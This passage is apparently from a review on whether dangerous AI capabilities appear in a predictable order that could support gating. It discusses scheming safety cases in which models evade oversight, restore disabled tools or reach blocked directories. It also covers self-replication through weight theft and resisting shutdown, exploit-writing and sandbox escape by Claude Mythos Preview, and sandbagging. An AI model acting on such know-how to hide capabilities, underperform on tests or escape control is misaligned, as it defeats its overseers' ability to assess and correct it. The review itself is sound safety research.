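Liu and colleagues tested directly whether different models learn skills in the same order. Their *implicit curriculum hypothesis* is that skills emerge during pretraining in a stable order, with combined skills emerging after their component skills, and that this order is much the same across models. They needed published checkpoints from throughout training, so they used models from four families, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They count nine models in the text but list ten in their main results table, and ten models give the 45 pairs they compare.

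The study followed each model for up to its first trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. It gives the distance between checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens, but it also reports about 20 checkpoints per model, which would be 50 billion tokens apart if spread evenly over a trillion. At either spacing, the study cannot show which of two skills came first if both appeared between the same two checkpoints.

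At each checkpoint, the models attempted 91 tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or translating "hello" into French. Liu and colleagues built the other 38 by chaining simple tasks, so they knew which simple tasks each one combined. These composite tasks included turning "run" into "RUNNING", and translating the Spanish "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. A task counted as having emerged when the model's accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, set at 80 per cent in the main comparison.

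Every model learned early to copy text and answer simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to. The models then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to change word endings, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Harder tasks and combinations came last. Liu and colleagues also cite Mishra and colleagues (2025), who found that mathematical skills emerge in an order that correlates with the human school curriculum, although the models saw their text in random order.

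Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean over the 45 pairs was .81, with a range of .64 to .93. That is strong agreement between models that different groups trained on different text, but it still allows exceptions that would make a gate fail. Suppose one model learns five skills in the order A, B, C, D, E and another learns them in the order B, A, D, C, E. The rank correlation is .8, yet two of the four neighbouring pairs have changed places. If A is the warning sign and B is the dangerous skill, the second model acquires B before the warning appears.

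LLM360's Amber model was trained mainly on ordinary language and its Crystal model with an emphasis on computer code, yet the orders in which they acquire skills correlate at .87. This counts against the idea that the mix of text alone determines the order. Size seems to matter more. The order in the OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights correlates at .92 with that of a Pythia model of similar size, but at only .72 with that of the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. This may be partly because small models fail at the same hard tasks, which Liu and colleagues place together at the end of the order. Even so, the difference is a problem for a developer who hopes to work out the order on a small, cheap model and use it to set gates for a large one.

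The composite tasks come closer to testing whether some skills are prerequisites for others. In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 before both. Some of the 54 may be weak evidence of a fixed order, because a composite task counts as in order if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts, and perhaps also if it never emerges. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and the models' scores on these usually stayed at zero throughout training.

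The 22 inversions may be due to flaws in the tests of the simpler tasks. Someone who gives the first letter of a French translation by translating a word and then picking out its first letter must be able to do both steps. All three cases in which the composite task came before both parts involve finding a first letter. In the published examples, the simple first-letter task gives the model a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and expects "t", whereas the composite tasks use single words. A model might fail on the sentence for reasons unrelated to finding letters. Similarly, the simple test of capitals uses single letters, while most of the composite tasks ask for whole words in capitals.

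Small samples could explain other inversions. Several simple tasks have only 5, 10 or 20 questions, so one lucky guess can change when a skill appears to emerge. This explanation is less likely for the first-letter task, which has 190 questions.

Alternatively, the model may have another route to the composite task. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Khandelwal and Pavlick found that language models sometimes work through a combination step by step and sometimes produce the result directly. A model may have learned "RUNNING" from headlines before it can put arbitrary words into capitals. A developer could separate the two explanations by testing the part on exactly the inputs that the composite task uses. If the part then emerges first, the original test was poor. If the composite task still emerges first, the model probably doesn't need the part.

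Both explanations are bad for gating, because a developer who saw a low score on the simple task would have assumed that the model was still well short of doing the composite task, when it could already do it. This happened with tasks whose parts the researchers had chosen themselves, and nobody has built a dangerous capability from a known list of parts.

How closely models agree on the order of skills also depends on how researchers decide when a model has acquired a skill. Liu and colleagues tried a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a set fraction of its own best score on the task.

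| Mark for emergence | Mean rank correlation over 36 pairs |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | .86 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | .79 |
| Half of the model's best score | .53 |
| Four-fifths of the model's best score | .50 |

With relative marks, the agreement between some pairs of models fell to about .08, which is almost none. Liu and colleagues reasonably suggest that relative marks mislead because a weak model can pass them without real competence. A model whose best score on a task is 10 per cent reaches half of its best at 5 per cent. But fixed marks are also biased, since almost any model passes 80 per cent early on easy tasks and late on hard ones, whether or not the hard tasks depend on the easy ones. Some of the agreement at fixed marks therefore probably reflects shared difficulty, which doesn't give a gate a prerequisite skill to block.

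Liu and colleagues also tried to use activity inside the model to predict when it would learn a composite task. For each task, they averaged this activity at the point where the model begins its answer. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. They used this similarity to estimate a composite task's whole learning curve from the curves of the other tasks. The estimates accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. In one model, the predicted accuracy for translating French into English capitals was off by less than two percentage points on average.

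Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to monitor whether a model is developing ahead of or behind schedule. Their prediction method has two weaknesses as an early warning of new dangers. First, it relied heavily on other composite tasks. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, so the learning history of the component skills was a poor predictor of when a model would learn to combine them. Second, the method uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how a model acquired a skill but cannot predict a skill the model still lacks.

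### Hierarchies among finished models

Other researchers look for a hierarchy in the scores of finished models. Liu and colleagues report that Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three underlying abilities: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Maimon and colleagues (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight. The number evidently depends on which models and tests researchers include, and neither result puts the abilities in order.

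In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analyzed a public leaderboard with the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Many of these models were fine-tuned from a few base models, and the researchers compared the patterns of scores among models fine-tuned from different base models. They then searched for the causal order of three hidden abilities that best fitted the scores, and found that it was general problem-solving, then following instructions, then advanced mathematics.

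The order does not hold for all base models. Of the eight most common, only five had descendants with roughly the same pattern of scores. Jin and colleagues found that the causal order fitted best when they also left out one of those five, and they limit their conclusions to the remaining four.

They also tested part of the order by training base models to follow instructions and checking whether this improved their mathematics. Gemma-2-9B is not one of the four models they used to infer the causal order.

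| Base model | Instruction following, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

Mathematics scores rose by three to five points in the two Qwen models and not at all in Llama-3-8B, even though its instruction following had quadrupled. Jin and colleagues interpret this as support for a causal link between the two skills that is stronger in Qwen models than in Llama models. At most, the results show that instruction following helps a model learn mathematics, and they may not show even that. As Jin and colleagues point out, a mathematics benchmark requires answers in an exact format, so a model that follows instructions better can score higher without reasoning any better. Instruction following may therefore be necessary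 only for passing the test, and a developer who withheld it could produce a model with low scores but unchanged mathematical ability.

General problem-solving, at the top of the proposed order, is no more promising as a place to halt development. It improves mainly with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and it is what developers are trying to build.

### Skills that help and skills that are necessary

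The order of skills also depends on what counts as one skill. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill by the data that teaches it. It draws an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an even mixture of A and B data learns B with no more data in total than a model trained on B data alone. The arrow means that A is worth including in training, but not that B requires it.

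Chen and colleagues drew such graphs for three collections of text and counted how many of the possible arrows were present. Alpaca, divided by type of instruction, had 97.4 per cent of them, Natural Instructions, divided by category of task, had 42.7 per cent, and a collection of legal texts, divided by source, had 3.9 per cent. The collections differ in both their text and how they were divided, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But the researchers also note that dividing a collection at random produces a graph with every possible arrow, because a model then learns much the same things from each part. They conclude that only some ways of grouping data produce a meaningful order.

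The graph has 97.4 per cent of the possible arrows, so in nearly every pair of skills, each must help with the other. The arrows therefore cannot all be prerequisites, because two skills cannot each have to come before the other.

One of their experiments shows especially clearly that one skill can help a model learn another without being necessary for it. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and treated each digit of the answer as a separate skill. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but the model learned to give it in 32 per cent fewer training steps when it practised the tens digit at the same time. The arrow from the tens digit to the last digit therefore doesn't mark a prerequisite, and withholding practice on the tens would not block last-digit addition.

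Chen and colleagues also found a reduction in training steps, in a task where a dependency between skills is plausible. They gave the model puzzles in which each variable takes its value from the one before it, so finding the third value involves working out the first two. Training on all three positions brought the model to the same level on the third in 35.9 per cent fewer steps than training on the third alone. Only the puzzles have a logical dependency, yet the reductions in the two experiments are almost equal, so the size of a reduction does little to distinguish a prerequisite from a skill that merely helps the model learn another.

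The researchers also tried to find skills in the data automatically. They tested this on the puzzles, where they already knew which skill each text belonged to. Grouping texts by similarity of content reached at most 39 per cent accuracy, while grouping them by how the model's error on them fell over ten training runs reached 61 per cent. A developer who didn't know the correct groups in advance would do no better, and would not know which groups were wrong.

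*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. NeuroCogMap groups a model's internal features by function and arranges its capabilities in four layers: perception, representation, abstraction and application. To test whether lower layers support higher ones, Sun and colleagues invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. In some exercises the model had to find one fact in a given text, and in others it had to recall one fact from training. The higher-layer task required it to connect two facts.

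Researchers trained models of 70, 160 and 410 million weights from scratch, with five runs for each condition. Some models were trained on both the lower-level and higher-level tasks. Others were trained only on the higher-level task, but with two or three times as many examples of it, so that the first group would not do better simply because it had seen more examples in total. The models with lower-level training reasoned better in every setting. When the higher-level task required both facts from the text and facts from memory, training on both lower-level skills worked best.

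Fang and colleagues had called for this kind of experiment, among others, and the result is good evidence that practising the parts helps a model learn the combination. But it does not settle whether the parts are a prerequisite, because Sun and colleagues did not prevent the comparison group from learning the lower ability. A model that practises connecting two facts also practises finding each of them, even without separate exercises for that.

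### Repeated runs and larger models

Even a perfect record of one training run might not predict the order in which the next model acquires skills. A number called the *seed* determines the model's random starting weights and the random order of its training text. Two runs with the same design but different seeds produce different models. If the seed also affected the order of skills, a developer could not rely on an order observed in an earlier run.

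Van der Wal and colleagues tested this in 2025 with *PolyPythias*, a set of 50 training runs of Pythia models, 45 of them new. According to Liu and colleagues, van der Wal's team found consistent phases of learning across seeds and model sizes. That makes it unlikely that the broad order is an accident of one run. However, a gate may depend on which of two skills comes first within a phase. Liu and colleagues compared different models, not repeated runs of the same one, so their correlations combine the effects of the seed with those of model size, training text and design. With several runs of each model, they could have estimated how many of the 22 inversions came from chance.

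The studies that followed skills during training used models with at most 13 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. None followed a model through the reinforcement learning that developers now use to strengthen skills such as programming. The tests covered capital letters, translation, arithmetic, puzzles and facts about invented people, none of which is dangerous. These skills suit such research because the answers are easy to mark and researchers can combine the skills into tasks whose parts they already know. To study a network attack in the same way, researchers would first have to identify the skills it combines.

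## Whether the prerequisites of dangerous capabilities are known

Company researchers, a government institute and independent analysts have tried to list the skills that a dangerous capability depends on, mostly by working out what steps an attack or an escape would require. The lists are sensible and overlap a good deal. But none of these groups reports an experiment to test whether a model could gain the dangerous capability without one of the listed skills.

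### Precursors, zones and tripwires

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) makes the most explicit claim about prerequisites. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They define *precursory capabilities* as "but for" skills, meaning simpler ones without which a certain action is impossible. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how one failure could lead to another.

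Pistillo and Stix give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. Opening the lock takes skill with tools, a steady hand and knowledge of locks. More basically, the thief has to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. They would arrange the skills behind an AI danger in the same way, in zones that run from basic skills up to a *red line*, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would tell government AI institutes as soon as a model showed a precursor, and the institutes would guard that information more closely as models approached the red line. This would warn outsiders but wouldn't stop anyone's training. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that companies use the same skills as finer triggers in their safety policies, which is closer to gating.

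The thief example also shows how easily a helpful skill can be mistaken for a necessary one. Pistillo and Stix argue that a thief with locksmithing abilities is more effective than one without them. But locksmithing isn't necessary, because a thief who knows nothing about locks could use explosives or bribe a guard. Being able to see or feel the vault is much closer to a real prerequisite, but it is too basic to withhold, as reading is for a language model.

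Their AI example is *scheming*, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about how others can affect it. In later zones, it can reason that discovery would endanger its goals, then lie about those goals in tests, and finally do so under strong oversight. Pistillo and Stix point out that a model cannot reason about the need to undermine others' oversight if it cannot reason about others affecting it. This is convincing because the first kind of reasoning includes the second, as in Brainerd's measurement sequences. The order of other steps is less certain. A model might learn to give false answers about its goals because training happened to reward them, without ever reasoning about discovery.

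Pistillo and Stix present the scheming zones as an illustration and report no test of the order of the zones. They suggest that a fuller version should be a network, with arrows showing which skills lead to which. That would be an improvement, but it would also have to show where one skill can replace another.

Three leading developers had published lists of the precursors of autonomy by late 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed eight, including exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, listed seven, including problem solving and self-improvement. Google DeepMind listed only two, a model's ability to gain resources and its ability to sustain extra copies of itself. Those two, or something close to them, are the only items on all three lists. Some of the disagreement comes from how finely each company divides the subject, but if the prerequisites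 were well known, the lists should have more in common.

A *tripwire capability* is a different thing, because it is dangerous in itself. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the term for a capability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk, so that reaching it should trigger strong safeguards and, if needed, a delay. He proposes six:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
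- helping a state of moderate means to develop far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research.

Karnofsky arrived at these six by talking to company staff, the American and British AI safety institutes and relevant experts, then roughly estimating the damage. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in harm, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He calls the result a sketch and says further analysis may undermine any of the six. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

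Karnofsky's list does assume an order in one respect, since he left out some dangers that he expected another tripwire to give early warning of. For example, he expects AI to automate AI research before research in other fields, because developers are likely to push for it and the experiments are quick and need little physical work. These are good reasons to expect that order, but they concern incentives and convenience, and a company that put most of its effort into biology could reverse it.

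### Arguing from failure on easier tasks

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test anyone could run in practice. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so he would also let developers use cheaper ones, provided they can argue that passing the cheaper test is a prerequisite for passing the limit eval. A model that fails the cheaper test then probably lacks the dangerous capability.

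Developers can use this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system poses an acceptable risk. Testers call the easier task a *proxy task* because it stands in for the dangerous one. The argument is stronger if the model still fails the proxy task after testers fine-tune it on that task, because it is then less likely that the model had the skill and testers failed to bring it out. However, fine-tuning doesn't show that the dangerous task requires the ability to do the proxy task.

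That second doubt can change the answer considerably. Suppose that, before the test, a model has a 20 per cent chance of having the dangerous capability, and that 60 per cent of harmless models fail the proxy task. If only 5 per cent of dangerous models would also fail it, a failure lowers the chance that this model is dangerous to about 2 per cent. If 30 per cent of dangerous models would fail because there is another route to the danger, the chance is still about 11 per cent. Testers would need a collection of dangerous models to estimate what share of them would fail, but the test is meant to stop development before any exist.

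*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), presents a safety case of this kind for scheming. It argues that a model needs both *situational awareness* and *stealth* to cause severe harm by scheming. Situational awareness is the ability to work out its own circumstances and use that knowledge, and stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Showing that a model lacks either one is therefore enough for the safety case.

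Phuong and colleagues support these claims by reasoning about possible threats. They note that earlier researchers agree that a schemer needs situational awareness but disagree about how much and what kind. For stealth, they compare the model to an employee. Ordinary checks such as code review and security monitoring have historically prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under equally strong checks should need the stealth of a top human, which they set at the 95th percentile. This prerequisite depends on the workplace as much as on the model, so a company that checks its AI systems less carefully than its staff lowers the stealth required. They acknowledge that differences between AI systems and people could make their estimate wrong.

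"Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" sets five stealth challenges, in which a model has an official job and a secret side task, such as swaying a hiring decision without the person noticing. It also sets eleven situational-awareness challenges, in which the model has to notice something about its own set-up and then change or use it, for example by switching a disabled tool back on. The safety case holds for a model and its immediate successors as long as the model passes fewer than four stealth challenges or fewer than nine situational-awareness challenges. The team tested seven models and reports that the most capable passed two stealth challenges and three situational-awareness challenges. The team calls its exact thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and some of the human groups it used for comparison had only five people.

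The situational-awareness scores also show how hard it is to find an order even within one supposed prerequisite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained access to a blocked directory in 90 per cent of its attempts and used its own logs in 73 per cent, but restored the disabled tool in only 18 per cent. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, restored the tool in 36 per cent of its attempts but scored only 13 and 14 per cent on the other two challenges. The passing mark was 20 per cent, so Claude only just failed the tool challenge, and chance may have played a part. Still, the two models have nearly opposite strengths, which a Guttman scale would not predict, though Phuong and colleagues do not claim that their challenges form one.

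They also found that models succeeded far more often when told about the relevant settings. They take this to confirm that the models lacked awareness, not the ability to act on it. But it also means that a line in a prompt can supply much of what was missing, so a user may easily provide a prerequisite that a model lacks.

### Splitting self-replication into parts

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* addresses a different danger, an AI system that copies itself across the internet. The institute used a version of *fault tree analysis*, in which engineers start from an unwanted outcome and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. It concluded that a self-replicating system needs four capabilities:

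- obtaining a copy of its own weights
- installing itself on new computers
- getting the money or computing power to run there
- keeping its access and avoiding a return to human control.

The institute divided these into 20 families of tasks, with 65 individual tasks by one of its counts and 86 by another. In April 2025 it reported results for seven models, scoring each family by the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, or on nine when given only the hardest versions. The institute concluded that models that can't do all the tasks likely can't replicate by themselves, given its account of how replication works. Success on every task would not show that a model could replicate by itself.

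All of this depends on that model of replication, and an earlier list contradicts part of it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) also named four abilities: making money, using it to get computing power, installing and improving oneself on new systems, and changing strategy after failing. It did not require a model to take its own weights, since someone else might already have leaked or stolen them. Stealing weights is therefore a prerequisite only while the weights are secret. A program that rents access to a model over the internet could copy itself without having the weights.

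The lists agree more on other items. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts persistence, the ability to keep running despite attempts at shutdown, among the capabilities a system would need to escape human control. Its example of persistence is copying code and weights to new hardware.

According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the AI Security Institute's measure of self-replication capability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the institute found that the five best models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at the later ones. The stages follow the order in which a system would carry them out, but the results don't show that the later skills require the earlier ones. A model could learn to keep its access to a network before it learned to earn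 money.

### Why an order is hard to verify

The order in which capabilities appeared in past models shows only which came first, not whether the later ones required the earlier ones. Scale makes this record more misleading, because larger models with more training tend to improve at almost everything. Suppose more computation improves both cooking advice and chemistry, but models need less of it to pass a cooking test than a chemistry test. Every model that passes in chemistry will then also pass in cooking, although neither skill depends on the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing related models, but Jin and colleagues had thousands of models when they did this, while Google DeepMind's scheming tests and *RepliBench* each covered seven.

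A pattern seen in only a few models can still have many exceptions. Even if 35 per cent of models with a dangerous capability lacked its supposed prerequisite, there would be about a one in 20 chance that seven independent models with the capability all had the prerequisite. Ruling out a 5 per cent rate of exceptions to the same standard would take 59 models. Real models are not independent, because their developers borrow methods from each other and train on much the same text, so the number needed is higher. For a danger that no model yet poses, there are no cases to count.

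A fault tree contains only the routes that its builders thought of, and people may discover a missing route only when a model takes it. Pistillo and Stix aim to identify "all possible precursory capabilities" behind each red line, but nobody has a way to tell when such a list is complete.

For some dangerous capabilities, the most conclusive test is too dangerous to run. Karnofsky describes an ideal test for biological weapons, in which people without expertise would try to make and release one using a model and basic equipment. Since no one can do that, he suggests a similar task with a pathogen that does not spread among people. The AI Security Institute likewise ran *RepliBench* in a closed environment, with simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible. These are the right precautions, but whether the results apply to the real danger remains a matter of judgement.

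Even a correct order of capabilities may not last, because developers keep changing how they build models. Every model tested in *RepliBench* failed the identity check, which requires a convincing selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card. Developers released better image generators after the tests, and the institute expected scores on that task to improve substantially. Better image generation could therefore supply a missing part of self-replication, although few people would have watched image quality as a warning sign for it.

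### Cyber capability in Claude Mythos Preview

The record on cyber attack is fuller than on any other danger, because testers can let a model attack practice systems and a computer can check whether it got in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too capable at attacking software for general release. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained these skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. That is a stronger claim, because ordinary programming material can include many security problems even if nobody intends to teach the model to attack. Both claims rest on Anthropic's own account of its training.

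An attacker needs to find a flaw in software and then write an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would forbid. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In the company's internal tests, the model's success rate at writing exploits unaided was near zero. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and succeeded twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the later model Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more, according to the company's announcement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

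Two test sets from university researchers gave similar results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report them for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself. *ExploitBench* uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. *ExploitGym* uses 898 repaired flaws in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system and in many other programs. In both, the model receives a known flaw and has to exploit it.

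The AI Security Institute tested whole attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main exercise is to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| *ExploitBench*: flaws that led to full control of the V8 process, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
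| *ExploitGym*: successes with the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| *ExploitGym*: successes with any flaw | 36 | 226 |
| Simulated network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network: complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |

The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. A newer checkpoint did better a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's report that it completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second exercise, aimed at industrial equipment, in three of ten. The April version had never finished the second exercise, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the institute warned at the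 time against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

There is a good case that the prerequisites were foreseeable. Writing an exploit is a kind of programming, planning a long attack takes reasoning, and carrying it out unaided takes autonomy. Karnofsky had named finding and exploiting software flaws as a tripwire sixteen months earlier. He had chosen his tripwires partly because they might arrive soon, and had remarked that this work arguably suits language models. Scores had also been climbing for some time. Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level security challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

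Anthropic had its own warning from a study of *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move digital money. The amount its models could steal from these contracts in simulation had been doubling every 1.1 months, and the company expected the growth to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues report that it has instead doubled every 0.7 months for models since Claude Opus 4.5.

But knowing the prerequisites did not let anyone predict when the capability would arrive. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of security tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached that level around November 2026. Nobody could have calculated exactly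 this trend in advance, because two of the tests that best separate the newest models, *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*, came out only after Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues say that no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model when Anthropic announced it.

Models became good at finding software flaws before they became good at exploiting them, but a developer who tracked the first skill would not have learned how soon the second would follow. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that it is unclear how much Mythos Preview improved on them. On curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Finding flaws is also not strictly necessary for exploiting them, since the university tests give the model a flaw to exploit.

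The average number of completed steps was no clearer a signal. If every step in the simulated network were equally hard and a failure ended the attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed at each one about 95 per cent of the time and finish the whole attack in about 22 per cent of attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of ten. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen about 8 per cent of the time, so it could be bad luck, but more likely a few hard steps stopped the model. If so, a developer judging how close it was to a complete attack would need to know which steps those were and whether the next model would get past them.

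*ExploitBench* offers the best candidate for a real hierarchy. It divides writing an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers. All the models could trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 and later models also made progress inside the *sandbox*, a barrier that confines a web page's program to its own part of memory. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did in more than half of the 41 cases. This order is credible because much of it follows from the task. An attacker must trigger a flaw before using it to get past a barrier.

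If Anthropic had had this ladder when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would have seen that the model was on the middle rungs and could have set a gate there. That would have left about two months before Mythos Preview was announced, and less before training produced the capability. The gate would also have covered only attacks of this kind, and *ExploitGym* shows that models readily find other ways in. Mythos Preview used a different flaw from the one the testers had chosen in 69 of its 226 successes, and Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of its 36.

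Gates on the more general prerequisites would cover more routes, but they would also make the model less useful, as already described. A developer would also have to guess where to set them, because none of the lists above includes the level of coding skill, reasoning or autonomy that is enough for writing exploits.

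## Whether tests can show which stage a model has reached

*ExploitBench* placed Claude Opus 4.6 on the middle rungs of its ladder because the model failed the tasks above them. A developer who set a gate at that level would be relying on the third premise of the argument for gating, that tests show whether a system has a capability. But a failed test shows only that a model did not complete a task when prompted in a particular way.

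Psychologists distinguish *competence*, which is having an ability, from *performance*, which is using it in a given situation. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual person who normally speaks one of their two languages, so that a listener might never find out they know the other. Passing a test is therefore much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one, provided that the model did not cheat.

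### A capability that ordinary prompts did not reveal

Park and colleagues studied this gap in small image models whose training they fully controlled. These were *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a description. Each model's training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. A model that had learned to treat colour and size separately should be able to draw a small blue circle anyway.

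Early in training, when asked for a small blue circle, the models drew something like one of the circles they had been trained on. The researchers took checkpoints from five training runs and made the request in three ways: by giving the ordinary description, by describing the colour as a stronger blue than usual, or by adjusting the model's internal representation of the request towards "blue" and "small".

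| Way of asking | When the models could draw a small blue circle |
|---|---|
| Ordinary description | after about 8,000 training steps in some runs, never in others |
| Exaggerated colour | after about 6,000 steps, consistently |
| Adjusted internal representation | after about 6,000 steps, consistently |

A gate at 7,000 steps that used only ordinary descriptions would have missed the capability in all five runs. In the runs that never responded to ordinary descriptions, repeating the test would not have revealed it either. The exaggerated colour is especially relevant to gating because any user can change a request, whereas adjusting the internal representation requires access to the model.

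To find out what the models learned after step 6,000, Park and colleagues took a finished model's component for processing descriptions and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change too, checkpoints from about step 6,000 onward could draw small blue circles. The later training seems mainly to have connected ordinary descriptions to an ability the models already had.

A test on photographs of faces gave a more extreme result. A model that had seen no women in hats never learned to produce a picture of one from an ordinary description in 2 million training steps. But from about 500,000 steps on, it could produce one when the researchers adjusted its internal representation.

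None of the methods worked before the turning point, and the two unusual ones started working at about the same time. If dangerous capabilities behaved the same way, one good method would be enough to tell a hidden capability from a missing one. But Park and colleagues knew exactly which concepts to look for and could work out the right adjustment, while a tester looking for a new kind of attack would not know what to adjust. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up was simple and mostly artificial.

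### Bringing out what a language model can do

*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools and further training to get the best performance from a model. Park and colleagues describe an early example. Language models did poorly on several tasks in a large collection called BIG-Bench, but other researchers then got much better scores on the same tasks by having the models write out their reasoning before answering.

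A tester who doesn't let a model reason in writing could still place it several stages too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. It estimates the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Without written reasoning, Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Leading models that can reason in writing and use tools have horizons of many hours, but on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

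METR, which publishes the best-known measurements of time horizons, puts considerable work into elicitation. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers first try a model on a small set of practice tasks, choose suitable software for running it, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each of the main tasks and check that it didn't cheat and that the limits on its runs weren't too tight. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

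A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer may have trained it to underperform, or its own reasoning may lead it to do so. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. But further training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance.

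The same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been holding back, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model was. That hardly matters for a gate, because a dangerous capability counts even if it appears only after light training. Fine-tuning before the test is therefore one of the best protections a gate can have. But testers need correct examples to train on, and they may have none for an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

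### Whether an early system can hide what it can do

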